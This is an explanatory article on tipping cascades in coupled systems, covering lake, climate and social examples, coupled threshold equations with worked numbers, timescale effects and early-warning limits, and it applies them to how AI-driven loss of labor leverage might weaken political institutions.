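# Tipping cascades among interacting subsystems

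## What a tipping cascade is

A tipping cascade is a sequence in which one part of a larger system crosses a threshold and switches to a different lasting state, which causes another part to cross its own threshold. Climate scientists use the idea to study whether a melting ice sheet could disrupt an ocean current, and economists use similar models to study how one bank's failure causes others to fail. The idea also bears on whether political institutions or culture would become easier to tip if artificial intelligence meant that employers and states no longer needed most people's work.

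That question concerns three domains of society. In the economy, people could lose labor's economic leverage, the influence they have because employers, states and armies need their work. In politics, those who govern could stop depending on the people they govern. In culture, AI systems could take over people's role in making and choosing the stories, norms and beliefs that others live by. A lasting loss of human influence in any of these domains is called disempowerment, and the gradual disempowerment argument holds that such losses could reinforce one another without any sudden seizure of power by AI. Whether this counts as "tipping" depends on what the word means, which is easier to see in a lake than in a society.

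### A lake that turns turbid

A shallow lake can hold clear water full of submerged plants, or turbid water full of phytoplankton, the drifting algae that turn it green. Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, count such lakes among the best-documented ecosystems thought to have two stable states. We can measure the lake's state by the amount of phytoplankton. The outside pressure is the flow of nutrients from farmland, wastewater and storm drains. While the water is clear, extra nutrients do little, because the plants hold down the sediment and hinder the algae. The threshold is the level of nutrients beyond which the plants can no longer do this.

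*Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, Communications Sustainability, 2026) describes what happens next. Algae cloud the water and block the light, killing the plants below. The loss of these plants removes a competitor of the algae and loosens the sediment. Dead algae enrich the lake bed, which becomes a source of nutrients itself, and low oxygen makes it release more phosphorus. The fish population shifts toward species that eat zooplankton, the tiny animals that had been grazing on the algae. Each of these changes strengthens the others.

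The lake now stays turbid even if the nutrient inflow falls back to its level just before the change. Suppose the lake turned turbid when inflow reached 100 units. Cutting inflow to 95 would not clear it, and managers might have to cut it to 50 or dredge the sediment. Hysteresis means that undoing the change that caused a switch is not enough to reverse the switch. A tipping element is a subsystem that can switch to a different self-sustaining state once it crosses a threshold.

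Ecologists dispute even this textbook case. Krueger and colleagues cite research in which phytoplankton increases linearly with nutrients over periods of several years, with no sign of two stable states. Other lakes swing regularly between clear and turbid, because the plants that clear the water also build up nutrients that later cause the plants to decline. Depth and circulation matter too. Calling a lake a tipping element therefore requires evidence from that particular lake, and calling a parliament or a labor market one requires at least as much.

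### Three requirements

Abrams and colleagues wrote their paper partly because people had begun to apply "tipping point" to almost any large change. They reserve the term for changes with three properties: self-reinforcing feedback, threshold behavior and persistence.

A feedback is strong enough to drive tipping when a change that passes once around the loop causes at least as much further change. In symbols, Δx(t + 1) = g × Δx(t), where Δx(t) is the change in round t and g is the loop gain. If g is 0.5, one unit of change adds half a unit, then a quarter, and the total approaches two units. If g is 1.2, each round adds more than the last, and the total keeps growing after the original push has ended.

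Threshold behavior means that a small increase in pressure produces a large response where earlier increases produced small ones. The threshold is rarely a single number. Abrams and colleagues explain that the critical level of deforestation for the Amazon rainforest depends on temperature, rainfall, carbon dioxide and fire. Depending on how these combine, the forest may remain stable with half of it cleared or collapse with a fifth cleared. This matters for cascades because the condition of a neighboring subsystem can also move the threshold.

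Tipping requires a change that persists, but the change can be reversible. A collapsed power grid counts as tipped because it stays down until crews repair it. Ice sheets, at the other extreme, would take millennia to regrow.

Many familiar changes don't meet all the criteria for tipping. Smartphones had strong network effects and locked their users in, but Abrams and colleagues find no sharp threshold in their adoption. Gradual global warming lacks the required self-reinforcing feedback. Arctic sea ice loss has a feedback, because dark water absorbs more sunlight than ice does, but it may have neither a threshold nor persistence.

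Social systems are harder to judge. Some clearly contain reinforcing loops. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) gives the example of poverty traps, in which low income, poor education or disease keeps people poor despite development efforts. But Abrams and colleagues rate thresholds as weakest in social systems, because people can see a threshold coming and act to shift it. They also rate persistence there as only moderate. They still list democratic collapse as having all three properties, citing cascades of institutional breakdown, rapid changes of regime and the need to rebuild institutions afterwards. The same comparison gives a threshold of about 4 °C of warming for the Atlantic's overturning currents but no figure for democracy, so it is safer to treat democratic collapse as a candidate than as an established case.

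### Links and the three patterns

A tipping cascade requires a link, or coupling, between tipping elements, so that one subsystem's state influences another's dynamics. The influencing subsystem is upstream and the influenced one is downstream. For instance, meltwater from Greenland can slow the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. This link is destabilizing, because tipping upstream makes tipping downstream more likely. Links can also be stabilizing. A slower Atlantic circulation may bring less rain to the northern Amazon but more to the south, as Krueger and colleagues note, and more rain would help the southern forest withstand drought. *Structural controllability and management of cascading regime shifts* (2025) makes the general point that interactions between shifts can raise or lower the odds of tipping.

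The effect of a destabilizing link depends on how close the downstream subsystem already is to its threshold. In *What do we mean, 'tipping cascade'?*, Klose, Wunderling and colleagues (2021) showed this with a very simple model of two identical tipping elements. Each element is under its own outside pressure, and its state adds to the pressure on the other. The researchers slowly raised the pressure on the upstream element until it tipped, while holding the pressure on the downstream element fixed. They then repeated the run with the downstream element closer to its threshold.

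In a *two-phase cascade*, the downstream element starts far from its threshold. When the upstream element tips, the downstream one shifts a little and settles, and it tips only if the pressure on the upstream element keeps rising. Stopping that rise during the pause can prevent the second tipping. A possible natural example comes from the end of the Eocene, about 34 million years ago, when carbon dioxide was slowly falling. Oxygen isotopes from that time change in steps, which may reflect a shift in the Atlantic circulation followed by one in the Antarctic ice sheet.

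When the downstream element was somewhat closer to its threshold, the result was a *domino cascade*, in which the upstream element's tipping is enough to tip the downstream one after a slight delay. Holding the pressure steady no longer prevents this. When the downstream element was very close to its threshold, the two tipped almost together in a *joint cascade*, and an observer could not tell which tipped first.

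The patterns also differ in how much warning they give. A system approaching this kind of threshold tends to recover more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations grow and successive measurements become more alike. Klose and colleagues found that before a domino cascade, these signs increased only in the upstream element. In the downstream element they stayed flat at a somewhat raised level, and there was no pause between the two tipping events in which to measure them again. In a two-phase cascade, the downstream signs jump once the upstream element has tipped, but a smaller jump can occur even when the downstream element does not tip.

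These results come from a model of two identical elements under slowly rising pressure with little random disturbance. An economy and a culture surely differ in their thresholds and speed, so the model shouldn't be used to predict dates or probabilities. It does show why the type of cascade matters. If labor's loss of leverage began a two-phase cascade, a government that then halted further automation might still save its political institutions, whereas in a domino cascade the same measure would come too late.

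### Events close in time

Researchers disagree about whether a cascade has to be causal. Klose and colleagues found that some require one tipping to cause the next, while others mean only that abrupt changes follow one another. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, conclude that a two-phase cascade need not be causal. That conclusion seems too weak for the model of Klose and colleagues, because the rising pressure acts only on the upstream element and can reach the downstream one only through the link. The caution is fair in nature, where falling carbon dioxide could have acted on the ocean and the ice sheet separately.

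A shared driver is an outside pressure that acts on several subsystems at once and can tip them together without any link between them. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Contagious collapses* (2018) gives the present-day example of climate change, which causes lasting shifts in both tropical coral reefs and the Arctic. These shifts can coincide without either depending on the other. Distinguishing a shared driver from a cascade requires knowing whether the downstream subsystem would have tipped at the same pressure if the upstream one had not tipped. Modelers can test this by removing the link and rerunning the model, but historians cannot rerun past events.

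The evidence for real cascades is easy to overread. In *Cascading regime shifts within and across scales*, Rocha, Peterson and colleagues compared 30 types of regime shift, the ecologists' term for a large, abrupt and persistent change in a system. They looked for one-way domino effects and two-way feedbacks, with shared drivers as the control case, and found at least one plausible dependence in 45% of the possible pairs. The Stockholm Resilience Centre explains that a connection in their data means at least one published paper offers some evidence of a causal relationship. The 45% therefore counts possible routes for a cascade rather than observed cascades. *Network resilience* (2020) describes domino effects among these shifts as uncommon. Shared drivers, by contrast, are common. In *Regime shifts in the anthropocene*, Rocha, Peterson and Biggs (2015) found that the drivers of different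 shifts strongly co-occur, so global change is likely to raise the risk of many shifts at the same time.

For society, the obvious shared driver is AI. The systems that replace workers could also make surveillance cheaper and fill the media with AI-generated material. Politics and culture might then tip even if workers kept all their leverage, and a policy that protected jobs would do little to prevent it. A shared driver and a cascade can also operate together. Rocha and colleagues note that many ecological shifts amplify the drivers of others, and a government that no longer needed its workers might likewise deploy more AI. Evidence that the three domains are declining at the same time would not by itself show a link between them.

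### Where the idea came from

The modern use of "tipping point" began with descriptions of racial change in American neighborhoods. The Center for the Study of Federalism credits Morton Grodzins, of the University of Chicago, with the term "tip point" for the stage at which growth in a white area's black population led white families to leave for good. Merriam-Webster's *The Racist Origins of 'Tipping Point'* quotes his October 1957 article in Scientific American, which reported that real estate operators already talked among themselves about "tipping a building."

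The economist Thomas Schelling later turned the observation into a model, following earlier work by James Sakoda. Simulated households on a checkerboard move when they dislike the mix of their neighbors. Sharp segregation can result even if every household would accept a mixed area and only prefers not to be in the minority. Krueger and colleagues report that early studies of real cities found no universal tipping point, while later ones found thresholds that varied from city to city and with racial attitudes. Between 1970 and 2010, tipping became less closely associated with those attitudes and more with whether people had housing options elsewhere, which suggests a different mechanism from Schelling's. Critics also say his model leaves out discriminatory policy and unequal wealth.

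In the 1970s the French mathematician René Thom classified the ways a smooth change in conditions can produce a jump in behavior, work that became known as catastrophe theory. Zeeman's *Catastrophe Theory*, a 1976 article in Scientific American, suggested that the theory's most important uses might be in biology and the social sciences. Zeeman's best-known example is a dog that feels both rage and fear. If an attacking dog grows more afraid, it keeps attacking until it suddenly flees. If a frightened dog grows angrier, it also switches suddenly to attacking, but at a different balance of rage and fear. The article applied the same model to human arguments and self-pity.

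Criticism soon followed. Sussmann and Zahler (1978), in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, objected that many models based on catastrophe theory rested on ambiguous or far-fetched hypotheses and merely restated the fact that discontinuities exist. The objection still has force, because saying that a democracy "tipped" adds nothing to saying that it fell suddenly unless the speaker can name the feedback and give some reason to expect a threshold. Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, agrees that the theory became a fad and was misused, but thinks economists went too far in dropping it altogether. The theory's earliest published application in economics was Zeeman's 1974 model of stock market bubbles and crashes.

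Ecologists had meanwhile taken up the idea of alternative stable states, most often using lakes as their example. Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* made the phrase popular in 2000, and over the following years climate researchers adopted it for thresholds they had long discussed under more technical names. *Tipping point* (2022), from Making Science Public, recounts this history. In 2008 Timothy Lenton and colleagues published a list of tipping elements in the Earth's climate. Researchers then turned from single elements to the links between them, and in 2021 Klose and colleagues cited studies of spreading transitions in chains of lakes, in ice sheets and ocean currents, and in coupled parts of the economy and finance.

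## How one subsystem's tipping lowers another's threshold

Two equations are enough to show how a link between subsystems moves a threshold, and by how much. Klose, Karle and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate*, used them to study lakes joined by a stream and the link between Greenland's ice and the Atlantic circulation. Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza (2014), in *Coupled catastrophes*, had already solved the simplest case, in which one element influences another but is not influenced in return.

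### One element on its own

The first equation describes a single tipping element:

dx/dt = x − x³ + c

Here x is the element's state, dx/dt is how fast that state changes, and c is the outside pressure. For a lake, x could be the amount of algae and c the inflow of nutrients. An x near −1 is the normal state, an x near +1 is the tipped state, and c = 0 is the middle of the range of pressures at which either state can last. The scale is arbitrary, so a negative c is just a low pressure.

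Suppose c is 0 and the element rests at −1. The x and −x³ terms cancel, so the state doesn't change. If a disturbance pushes the state up to −0.9, its rate of change is −0.9 + 0.73 = −0.17, and it drifts back down. If a larger disturbance pushes it past zero, to 0.1, the rate is about +0.1, and the state climbs until it reaches +1. The x term is the self-reinforcing feedback, and the −x³ term eventually stops the climb.

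Raising the pressure c shifts the normal state upward, slowly at first, from x = −1 at c = 0 to −0.88 at c = 0.2 and −0.79 at c = 0.3. The element can rest only where c = x³ − x. For negative x, the right-hand side reaches its maximum of 0.385 at x = −0.58, where its slope, 3x² − 1, is zero. Above that pressure, the element has no resting state at negative x, and the state rises to about 1.15. The *intrinsic threshold*, the pressure at which the element tips if it has no links, is therefore 0.385.

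The subsystem stays tipped when c is lowered back to 0.38, because the tipped state disappears only when c falls below −0.385. The gap between the two thresholds is the hysteresis in the model.

Klose and colleagues chose this equation because it is the simplest polynomial that behaves this way. It is the standard form of the cusp from catastrophe theory, and many more complicated systems have the same pattern of resting states once their axes are stretched and shifted. The match is only in shape, so the number 0.385 has no meaning for a real lake until someone has matched the model's units to measured ones.

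### Adding a link

Now let a first element influence a second. The first keeps its equation, with pressure c₁. The second gains one term:

dx₂/dt = x₂ − x₂³ + c₂ + d·x₁

The coupling strength d says how strongly the upstream state x₁ acts on the downstream element. Since c₂ and d·x₁ simply add up, the second element tips when their sum passes 0.385. Moving the link to the other side gives the *effective threshold*, the outside pressure at which the second element tips given the present state of the first:

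effective threshold = 0.385 − d·x₁

With a destabilizing link, d is positive. If the upstream element has tipped, x₁ is positive and the downstream threshold is lower than 0.385, which Klose and colleagues call *facilitated tipping*. If the upstream element is still in its normal state, x₁ is negative and the threshold is higher than 0.385, which is *impeded tipping*.

The third effect, *back-tipping*, can occur when a downstream element has tipped but its upstream neighbor has not. The neighbor pulls it back toward the normal state, so it can recover at a pressure that would have kept an isolated element tipped. With d = 0.2 and an upstream neighbor at −1, the downstream element recovers once its pressure falls below about −0.18, compared with −0.385 on its own. If the neighbor has tipped too, the pressure has to fall to about −0.62. Upstream tipping therefore makes downstream tipping easier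 to cause and harder to reverse, so it helps to restore the upstream element first. A negative d makes the link stabilizing and reverses all three effects.

### An example with numbers

In one example, a stream joins two lakes, with d = 0.2. The lower lake is under a pressure of 0.2, about half its intrinsic threshold. The pressure on the upper lake rises slowly.

Just before the upper lake tips, its state is −0.58. The lower lake's threshold is then 0.385 + 0.2 × 0.58, or about 0.50, well above that lake's pressure of 0.2. By the time the pressure on the upper lake reaches 0.4, the upper lake has tipped and settled at 1.16. The lower lake's threshold falls to 0.385 − 0.2 × 1.16, or about 0.15. The outside nutrient pressure on the lower lake is still 0.2, but this now exceeds the threshold, so the lake tips.

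The lower lake tips only if 0.2 + 1.16d exceeds 0.385, so the link strength d must be at least about 0.16. A weaker link would tip a lake under more pressure. Brummitt and colleagues describe the same relation as a "synchronizing window", the range of downstream pressures at which the upstream element's tipping sets off the downstream one. For d = 0.2 the window runs from about 0.15 to 0.50, and its width grows in proportion to d. In their example of two economies in recession, a boom in one lifts the other out only if the second is inside the window.

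If a third lake lies below the second, also under a pressure of 0.2 and connected by another link of 0.2, its threshold is about 0.58 while the second lake is clear. When the second lake tips, it settles at 1.17, slightly above the first, because it has a push from upstream as well as its own pressure. The third lake's threshold then falls to about 0.15, so it tips too. Klose and colleagues found this three-step cascade with the same pressures and links. The push does not fade along the chain because each lake that tips delivers a full-sized push of its own.

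Tipping can also skip a lake in the chain. Suppose the second lake is under a pressure of only 0.1. When the first lake tips, the second lake's threshold falls to 0.15, so the second lake stays clear, but its state rises from about −1.01 to −0.74. That rise lowers the third lake's threshold from 0.59 to 0.53. If the third lake is under a pressure of 0.55, it tips even though the second does not. Brummitt and colleagues call this a hop and looked for hops in the Arab Spring.

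They treated each country as an element and used Facebook friendships as links. They defined a hop as a chain of three countries in which protests began in the first, then in the third, and only later or never in the middle one. They found ten hops, including Egypt to Saudi Arabia to Bahrain, more than in 93% of versions of the data with shuffled dates. The evidence is thin because the data listed only each country's five closest Facebook partners, and people in the third country could have followed events in the first directly through the news. Still, it is a useful warning for anyone watching for a cascade in society, because a domain that looks stable may be passing on a disturbance.

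### Does an untipped neighbor do anything?

In the model of Klose and colleagues, an intact upstream element holds the downstream one back. *Interacting tipping elements increase risk of climate domino effects under global warming* (Wunderling, Donges and colleagues, 2021) makes the link act on x₁ + 1 instead of x₁. This term is zero at x₁ = −1, so a neighbor in its normal state exerts no influence. Wunderling and colleagues chose this form so that the direction of the influence depends only on the sign of d, not on the state of the neighbor. They also halve the coupling strength, so a d of 0.4 in their notation matches 0.2 in the lake example.

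The two forms give these thresholds for the lower lake:

| State of the upper lake | Klose and colleagues | Wunderling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intact (x₁ = −1) | 0.585 | 0.385 |
| About to tip (x₁ = −0.58) | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| Tipped (x₁ = 1.16) | 0.153 | −0.047 |

The lower lake's threshold drops by 0.347 in both columns when the upper lake tips, because 0.2 × (x₁ + 1) equals 0.2 × x₁ plus a constant 0.2. A modeler who switches from 0.2 × x₁ to 0.2 × (x₁ + 1) must subtract 0.2 from the lower lake's pressure to describe the same lake, so the pressure becomes 0 instead of 0.2. The pressure is still 0.30 below the threshold before the upper lake tips and about 0.05 above it afterwards.

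The intrinsic threshold has a different meaning in each form. In both, removing the link leaves a threshold of 0.385. For Klose and colleagues, this figure describes an isolated lake, and a lake with an intact upstream neighbor has a higher threshold. For Wunderling and colleagues, the threshold is 0.385 whether an element is isolated or has an intact neighbor. This suits their use of the model, because they set c to 0.385 exactly when global warming reaches an element's critical temperature as estimated in the literature, and those estimates are easiest to read as describing each element with its neighbors intact.

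Other papers use close variants of the second form. *Dynamics of Tipping Cascades on Complex Networks* (Krönke, Wunderling and colleagues, 2019) sets the normal state at 0, so d times the state of an untipped neighbor is zero. *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements* (Ritchie, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) measures the upstream element's state relative to its starting value. In both versions, the minimum link strength that can cause a cascade is the downstream element's distance from its threshold divided by the size of the upstream change. In the 2025 paper's example, the downstream element starts 2 units from its threshold and the upstream element moves by about 3.9, so the minimum strength is about 0.51.

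The choice between the two forms doesn't matter while d stays fixed, but it affects whether stronger links are more dangerous. In the first form, a stronger destabilizing link gives the downstream element more protection before the upstream element tips and does more harm afterwards, whereas in the second form it only does harm. If the lower lake's pressure is held at 0.2 in both forms, without the correction, the weakest link sufficient to tip it falls from 0.16 in the first form to about 0.09 in the second (on the same scale). A finding that "links raise the risk" therefore depends partly on what the modeler took as the unlinked case.

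### Is labor's protection already counted?

The same choice arises when the upstream subsystem is the economy and the downstream one is politics. In the form used by Klose and colleagues, labor's economic leverage would protect political institutions, because a government that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has to take some account of them. An intact economy would therefore hold politics back from its threshold. In the form used by Wunderling and colleagues, democracies would have a certain resilience, which losing labor's leverage would reduce.

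Nobody has measured a political threshold the way ecologists measure a lake's. Almost everything we know about how much strain democracies can bear comes from countries whose governments and employers needed most people's work. That need gave people leverage, and whatever resilience these democracies showed in depressions and wars depended partly on it. Any political threshold we infer from this history therefore applies to a society where workers have that leverage.

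This makes two errors easy. The first is to count the same protection twice, by adding labor's leverage as a further safeguard to the historical record of democratic survival, which already reflects that leverage. The second, more serious error is to conclude that democracies would survive the end of labor's leverage because they have survived mass unemployment. Employers and armies still depended on a great many people during the mass unemployment of the 1930s, so that period shows how democracies fare when the upstream domain is weakened, not when it has tipped. In the lake example, the equivalent mistake is to observe that the lower lake's threshold is 0.585 while the upper lake is clear, and expect it to stay there after the upper lake turns turbid, when it would be 0.153.

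Neither form determines how large the drop would be. In the equations, an upstream element that tips goes from about −1 to more than +1, so its protection turns into a push of roughly equal size. The effect in a society may not be so symmetrical. If labor's loss of leverage only removed a protection, x₁ would stop at 0. The threshold in the example would then fall from 0.585 to 0.385, and politics under a pressure of 0.2 would not tip. For the threshold to fall to 0.153, the new economic situation would have to act against popular control, for instance because the owners of automated industry used their wealth to weaken it. Anyone arguing for a cascade from the economy to politics therefore has to specify whether the economic change would only remove a protection or also push against popular control.

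### What the model assumes

The model represents each subsystem as a single number. Wunderling and colleagues call this a strong simplification even for an ice sheet, though they argue that more detailed models of all four of their climate elements show similar pairs of stable states. In politics, a single number would have to represent elections, courts, policing and much else, which can change in different directions.

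Brummitt and colleagues make the most careful attempt to say what the variable for a country's state could measure. They use economist Timur Kuran's theory that people hide their real opinions because openly opposing the government is risky. The state is the share of people who publicly support the opposition, and the pressure is a slow shift in private opinion or in the risks of speaking out. Kuran's equations produce the same S-shaped set of resting states as the cusp, so a small shift can set off a sudden uprising. Money sent abroad by a successful opposition, or a shared identity, could then link countries. Brummitt and colleagues still describe their general model as "two steps removed from reality", since it simplifies theories that are themselves simplifications.

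Whether economic distress brings political tipping closer depends on how tipping is defined. In their data on sixteen Arab countries, protests started about three days earlier for each extra percentage point of unemployment. The relation is weak, with unemployment explaining only a quarter of the variation in start dates, but it suggests that people became more politically active as work disappeared. Economic distress may well bring tipping closer if tipping means a revolt, but it could work against tipping defined as a lasting loss of popular influence, at least while protest is still effective.

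As a first approximation, Wunderling and colleagues treat links as linear and separate, so twice the change upstream has twice the effect downstream, and the effects of several neighbors add up. Ritchie and colleagues show where this approximation fails. The flow of meltwater from Greenland into the Atlantic depends on how fast the ice is disappearing, not on how much has gone, so the downstream threshold recovers once the melting stops. A similar distinction applies to job losses. Anger over layoffs may fade when the layoffs end, whereas a loss of bargaining power lasts as long as employers can do without people. Only the loss of bargaining power fits a link that depends on the upstream state.

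Two neighbors can also have a joint effect on a subsystem, which adding up separately estimated links would miss. Ghosh and Shrimali (2025), in *Effect of higher-order interactions on tipping cascades on complex networks*, added a term that multiplies the states of two neighbors. Because the normal state is set at 0, the extra push is close to zero unless both neighbors have changed. In random networks of 100 elements, ordinary links of strength 0.05 were too weak for the first element's tipping to spread. Adding joint links of strength 0.5 caused nearly the whole network to tip. A political system might similarly withstand losing either labor's leverage or an independent press, but not both.

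The basic model assumes that the pressure, c, comes from outside and changes slowly, so nothing that tips alters it. In *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model*, Bdolach, Kurths and Yanchuk (2025) dropped this assumption and let each tipping element warm or cool the planet. Large cascades became less likely, mainly because a collapse of ocean circulation lowers the global temperature. In society, large cascades could become more likely if the first domain to tip led to more use of AI.

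The threshold of 0.385 also holds only if pressure rises slowly enough for the element to keep up. Fang and colleagues describe two other ways to tip. Random shocks can knock a system out of its state while the pressure is still below the threshold, and a fast enough change can do so even if the same change would be safe if it happened slowly. In their simple model of the Earth's temperature, the system keeps its state when conditions shift at a rate of 0.16 and loses it at 0.18, although the conditions start and end at the same values. Klose and colleagues say that rapid human influence makes this kind of tipping plausible for the Earth. AI is changing so quickly that it is at least as plausible for institutions that adapt through elections and court cases. In such cases a domain can take less pressure than its effective threshold suggests.

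### What a lower threshold means

With a lower threshold, the downstream element needs less outside pressure to tip, but it won't necessarily tip. At a pressure of 0.1, the lower lake in the example stays clear after its threshold falls to 0.15, and would stay clear indefinitely if nothing else changed.

To estimate how much a lower threshold raises the probability of political collapse, we also need to know roughly how close political systems already are to their thresholds, which the link alone does not tell us. For example, if 100 countries have the same political threshold and their pressures are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.15 raises the number of countries over it from about 17 to about 75. If every country's pressure were below 0.15, the same drop would tip none of them.

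The lower lake's threshold also begins to fall before either lake has tipped. As the upper lake's state rises from −1 to −0.58, the lower lake's threshold falls from 0.585 to 0.50, about a fifth of the total decline. A gradual weakening of labor's leverage could thus make politics somewhat more fragile even if the economy never reached its own threshold. Tipping causes the other four-fifths of the decline all at once, without a comparable rise in pressure that could serve as a warning.

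A lower threshold and a higher pressure are equivalent in the equation because c₂ and d·x₁ are only added together. In practice they may call for different remedies. Cheap surveillance directly raises the pressure on political freedom, and a law could limit it. Losing the ability to strike removes a source of resistance, which a limit on surveillance would not restore, though it could keep the total pressure below the threshold. Because the model does not distinguish between the two, it can show how much relief would be enough but not which kind is feasible.

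## The order and speed of tipping

The lakes in the earlier example all respond to change at the same speed, but linked subsystems often respond at different speeds. A coral reef can die within years, while a large ice sheet takes millennia to melt. This difference affects which subsystem finishes tipping first, how much time there is to intervene, and sometimes whether the downstream subsystem tips at all, but it does not change the effective threshold.

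### The ratio of the two speeds

Ritchie and colleagues studied the effect of speed with two elements and a link in one direction:

dx₁/dt = 3x₁ − x₁³ + c₁

ε · dx₂/dt = 3x₂ − x₂³ + M(x₁)

These are the lake equations on a different scale, with an intrinsic threshold of 2 instead of 0.385. M(x₁) is the push that the upstream element exerts on the downstream one. The new quantity, ε, is the downstream element's response time divided by the upstream element's. The downstream element responds 20 times as fast as the upstream one when ε is 0.05, and takes ten times as long when ε is 10.

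In an *accelerating cascade*, ε is much smaller than 1, so tipping spreads from a slow subsystem to a fast one, such as from Greenland's ice to the Atlantic circulation. In a *decelerating cascade*, ε is much larger than 1, and tipping spreads from fast to slow.

The outside pressure c₁ acts only on the upstream element. It rises smoothly from 0 to 4, on a timescale 20 times that element's response time. An element starts tipping when the pressure on it passes 2 and finishes when its state passes 1.8, which is close to the tipped state. The upstream element tips in the same way in every run, so any difference in the outcome comes from the link or from ε.

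### Seven possible sequences

Ritchie and colleagues distinguish seven sequences:

| Sequence | Accelerating cascade | Decelerating cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Only the upstream subsystem tips | Possible | Possible |
| Downstream tipping starts after upstream tipping has ended | Possible | Possible |
| Downstream tipping starts during upstream tipping and ends after it | Possible | Possible |
| Downstream tipping starts and ends during upstream tipping | Possible | Impossible |
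| Downstream tipping starts first and ends during upstream tipping | Possible | Possible |
| Upstream tipping starts and ends during downstream tipping | Impossible | Possible |
| Downstream tipping ends before upstream tipping starts | Possible | Possible |

Two of the entries are impossible because a long process cannot fit inside a short one. The three cascade patterns of Klose and colleagues include neither of these nested sequences, because both elements in each pattern tip at the same speed.

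The strength of the link largely determines which sequence occurs. With a linear link, the push is the coupling strength d times the distance the upstream state has moved from its starting value of −1.73. Upstream tipping ends at 1.8, when the state has moved 3.53. Any d above 2/3.53, or about 0.57, therefore takes the downstream element over its threshold of 2 before upstream tipping has ended. If d is between 0.51, the minimum for a cascade given earlier, and 0.57, the downstream element crosses its threshold only after upstream tipping has ended.

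At d = 1, the downstream element crosses its threshold when the upstream state reaches 0.27, in the middle of the upstream element's transition. Fast and slow downstream elements start tipping at the same moment, but a fast one finishes before the upstream element does, while a slow one finishes later.

If d is above roughly 3.5, the downstream element starts to tip first. By the time the upstream element reaches its own threshold, the rising pressure has moved its state from −1.73 to about −1.16, and a strong link turns this small shift into a push of more than 2. Ritchie and colleagues warn that this order can make the downstream tipping appear to have caused the upstream one, although their model has no link in that direction. If the outside pressure stopped rising between the two events, only the downstream element would tip.

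These sequences come from equations without random disturbances. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that such disturbances can shorten the delay between one tipping and the next. Disturbances that affect several subsystems together can make them tip at the same time. The order of events in a real cascade may therefore be less clear than in the table.

### Links that push only during the transition

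A linear link keeps pushing the downstream subsystem for as long as the upstream one stays tipped. A slow downstream subsystem therefore takes longer to tip, but the minimum coupling strength needed to tip it is 0.51 for any value of ε.

A *localized link* pushes only while the upstream subsystem is in transit between its two states. Greenland's meltwater acts roughly this way. Ritchie and colleagues represent the push as:

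M(x₁) = d / cosh(2(x₁ − 0.5))

The function cosh equals 1 at zero and grows quickly on either side, so the push peaks at d when the upstream state is 0.5. If d is 3, the push is about 0.07 at the start, 3 at the peak and 0.2 at the end. Downstream tipping cannot start after upstream tipping has ended, because the push has faded by then.

If d is below 2, the downstream element never reaches its threshold. If d is somewhat above 2, the element crosses its threshold briefly, and whether it tips depends on its speed. A fast element moves far enough to tip before the push fades, while a slow one has barely moved by then and drifts back to its normal state. Crossing the threshold briefly without tipping is called a *safe overshoot*.

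Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how large an overshoot can be. A system avoids tipping if

k × R × t² ≤ 16

where R is the greatest excess over the threshold, t is the time spent above it, and k is a constant for the system. Doubling the time cuts the tolerable excess to a quarter. They illustrated the rule with a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon, which shuts down if the share of sunlight reflected from the region slowly rises from 0.47 to above about 0.53. When reflection exceeded the threshold by up to 0.02 for 11 units of the model's time, the monsoon recovered. An excess of 0.03 for 13.3 units shut it down.

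The constant k is the square of the recovery rate divided by the distance to the threshold, measured just below the threshold. For the elements in the coupled model it is 12, so R × t² can be at most about 1.33. An excess of 0.5 can therefore last about 1.6 units of the downstream element's own time, which is 0.08 units of upstream time if ε is 0.05 and 16 units if ε is 10. With d = 2.5, the push peaks 0.5 above the threshold and stays above it for about 0.2 upstream units, so the fast element (ε = 0.05) tips and the slow one (ε = 10) recovers. The rule is an approximation for small, slow overshoots, but it closely matches the boundary that Ritchie and colleagues found in their simulations.

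*A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to a slow upstream subsystem linked to a fast downstream one. Its formula implies that slowing the upstream change can make the downstream subsystem more or less safe, depending on how the two are linked. If the push on the downstream subsystem depends on the upstream state, a slower transition leaves the peak unchanged and makes it last longer, which is more dangerous. If the push depends on how fast the upstream state is changing, a slower transition lowers the peak and can keep it below the threshold.

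The same distinction matters for proposals to slow down automation. If the main danger to politics is that layoffs come faster than welfare offices and retraining programs can handle, slower automation would reduce that danger. But if the danger is a halfway stage, when many people have lost their jobs and the state still relies on payroll taxes to support them, slower automation would prolong that stage. It would then help only if the government used the extra time to find another source of revenue.

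### Why downstream warning signs can fail

Researchers can forecast tipping from a subsystem's slowing recovery. They estimate the recovery rate, α, from how closely each measurement resembles the one before. If the pressure rises steadily, α² falls in roughly a straight line near the threshold and reaches zero there, so extending the line to zero gives a forecast of when the subsystem will tip. For example, if α² fell from 4 to 3 over ten years, the subsystem would reach its threshold in another thirty.

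A forecast of when the downstream subsystem will tip depends on the current trend continuing, and upstream tipping can end that trend. The push on the downstream subsystem changes as slowly as the outside pressure until the upstream subsystem begins to tip, and then it changes at the speed of the upstream transition. A forecast of thirty years may then be useless, and any reliable warning may come only after upstream tipping has started.

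Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues tested such forecasts in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025), using a model with a downstream element 20 times as fast as the upstream one. They ran 1,000 simulations with random link strengths. For each forecast date and time horizon, they compared 100 runs in which the downstream element tipped with 100 in which it did not. With a linear link, the forecasts distinguished the two groups somewhat, but less well than forecasts for an upstream element did. With a localized link, they were no better than random guesses until the upstream element was already tipping.

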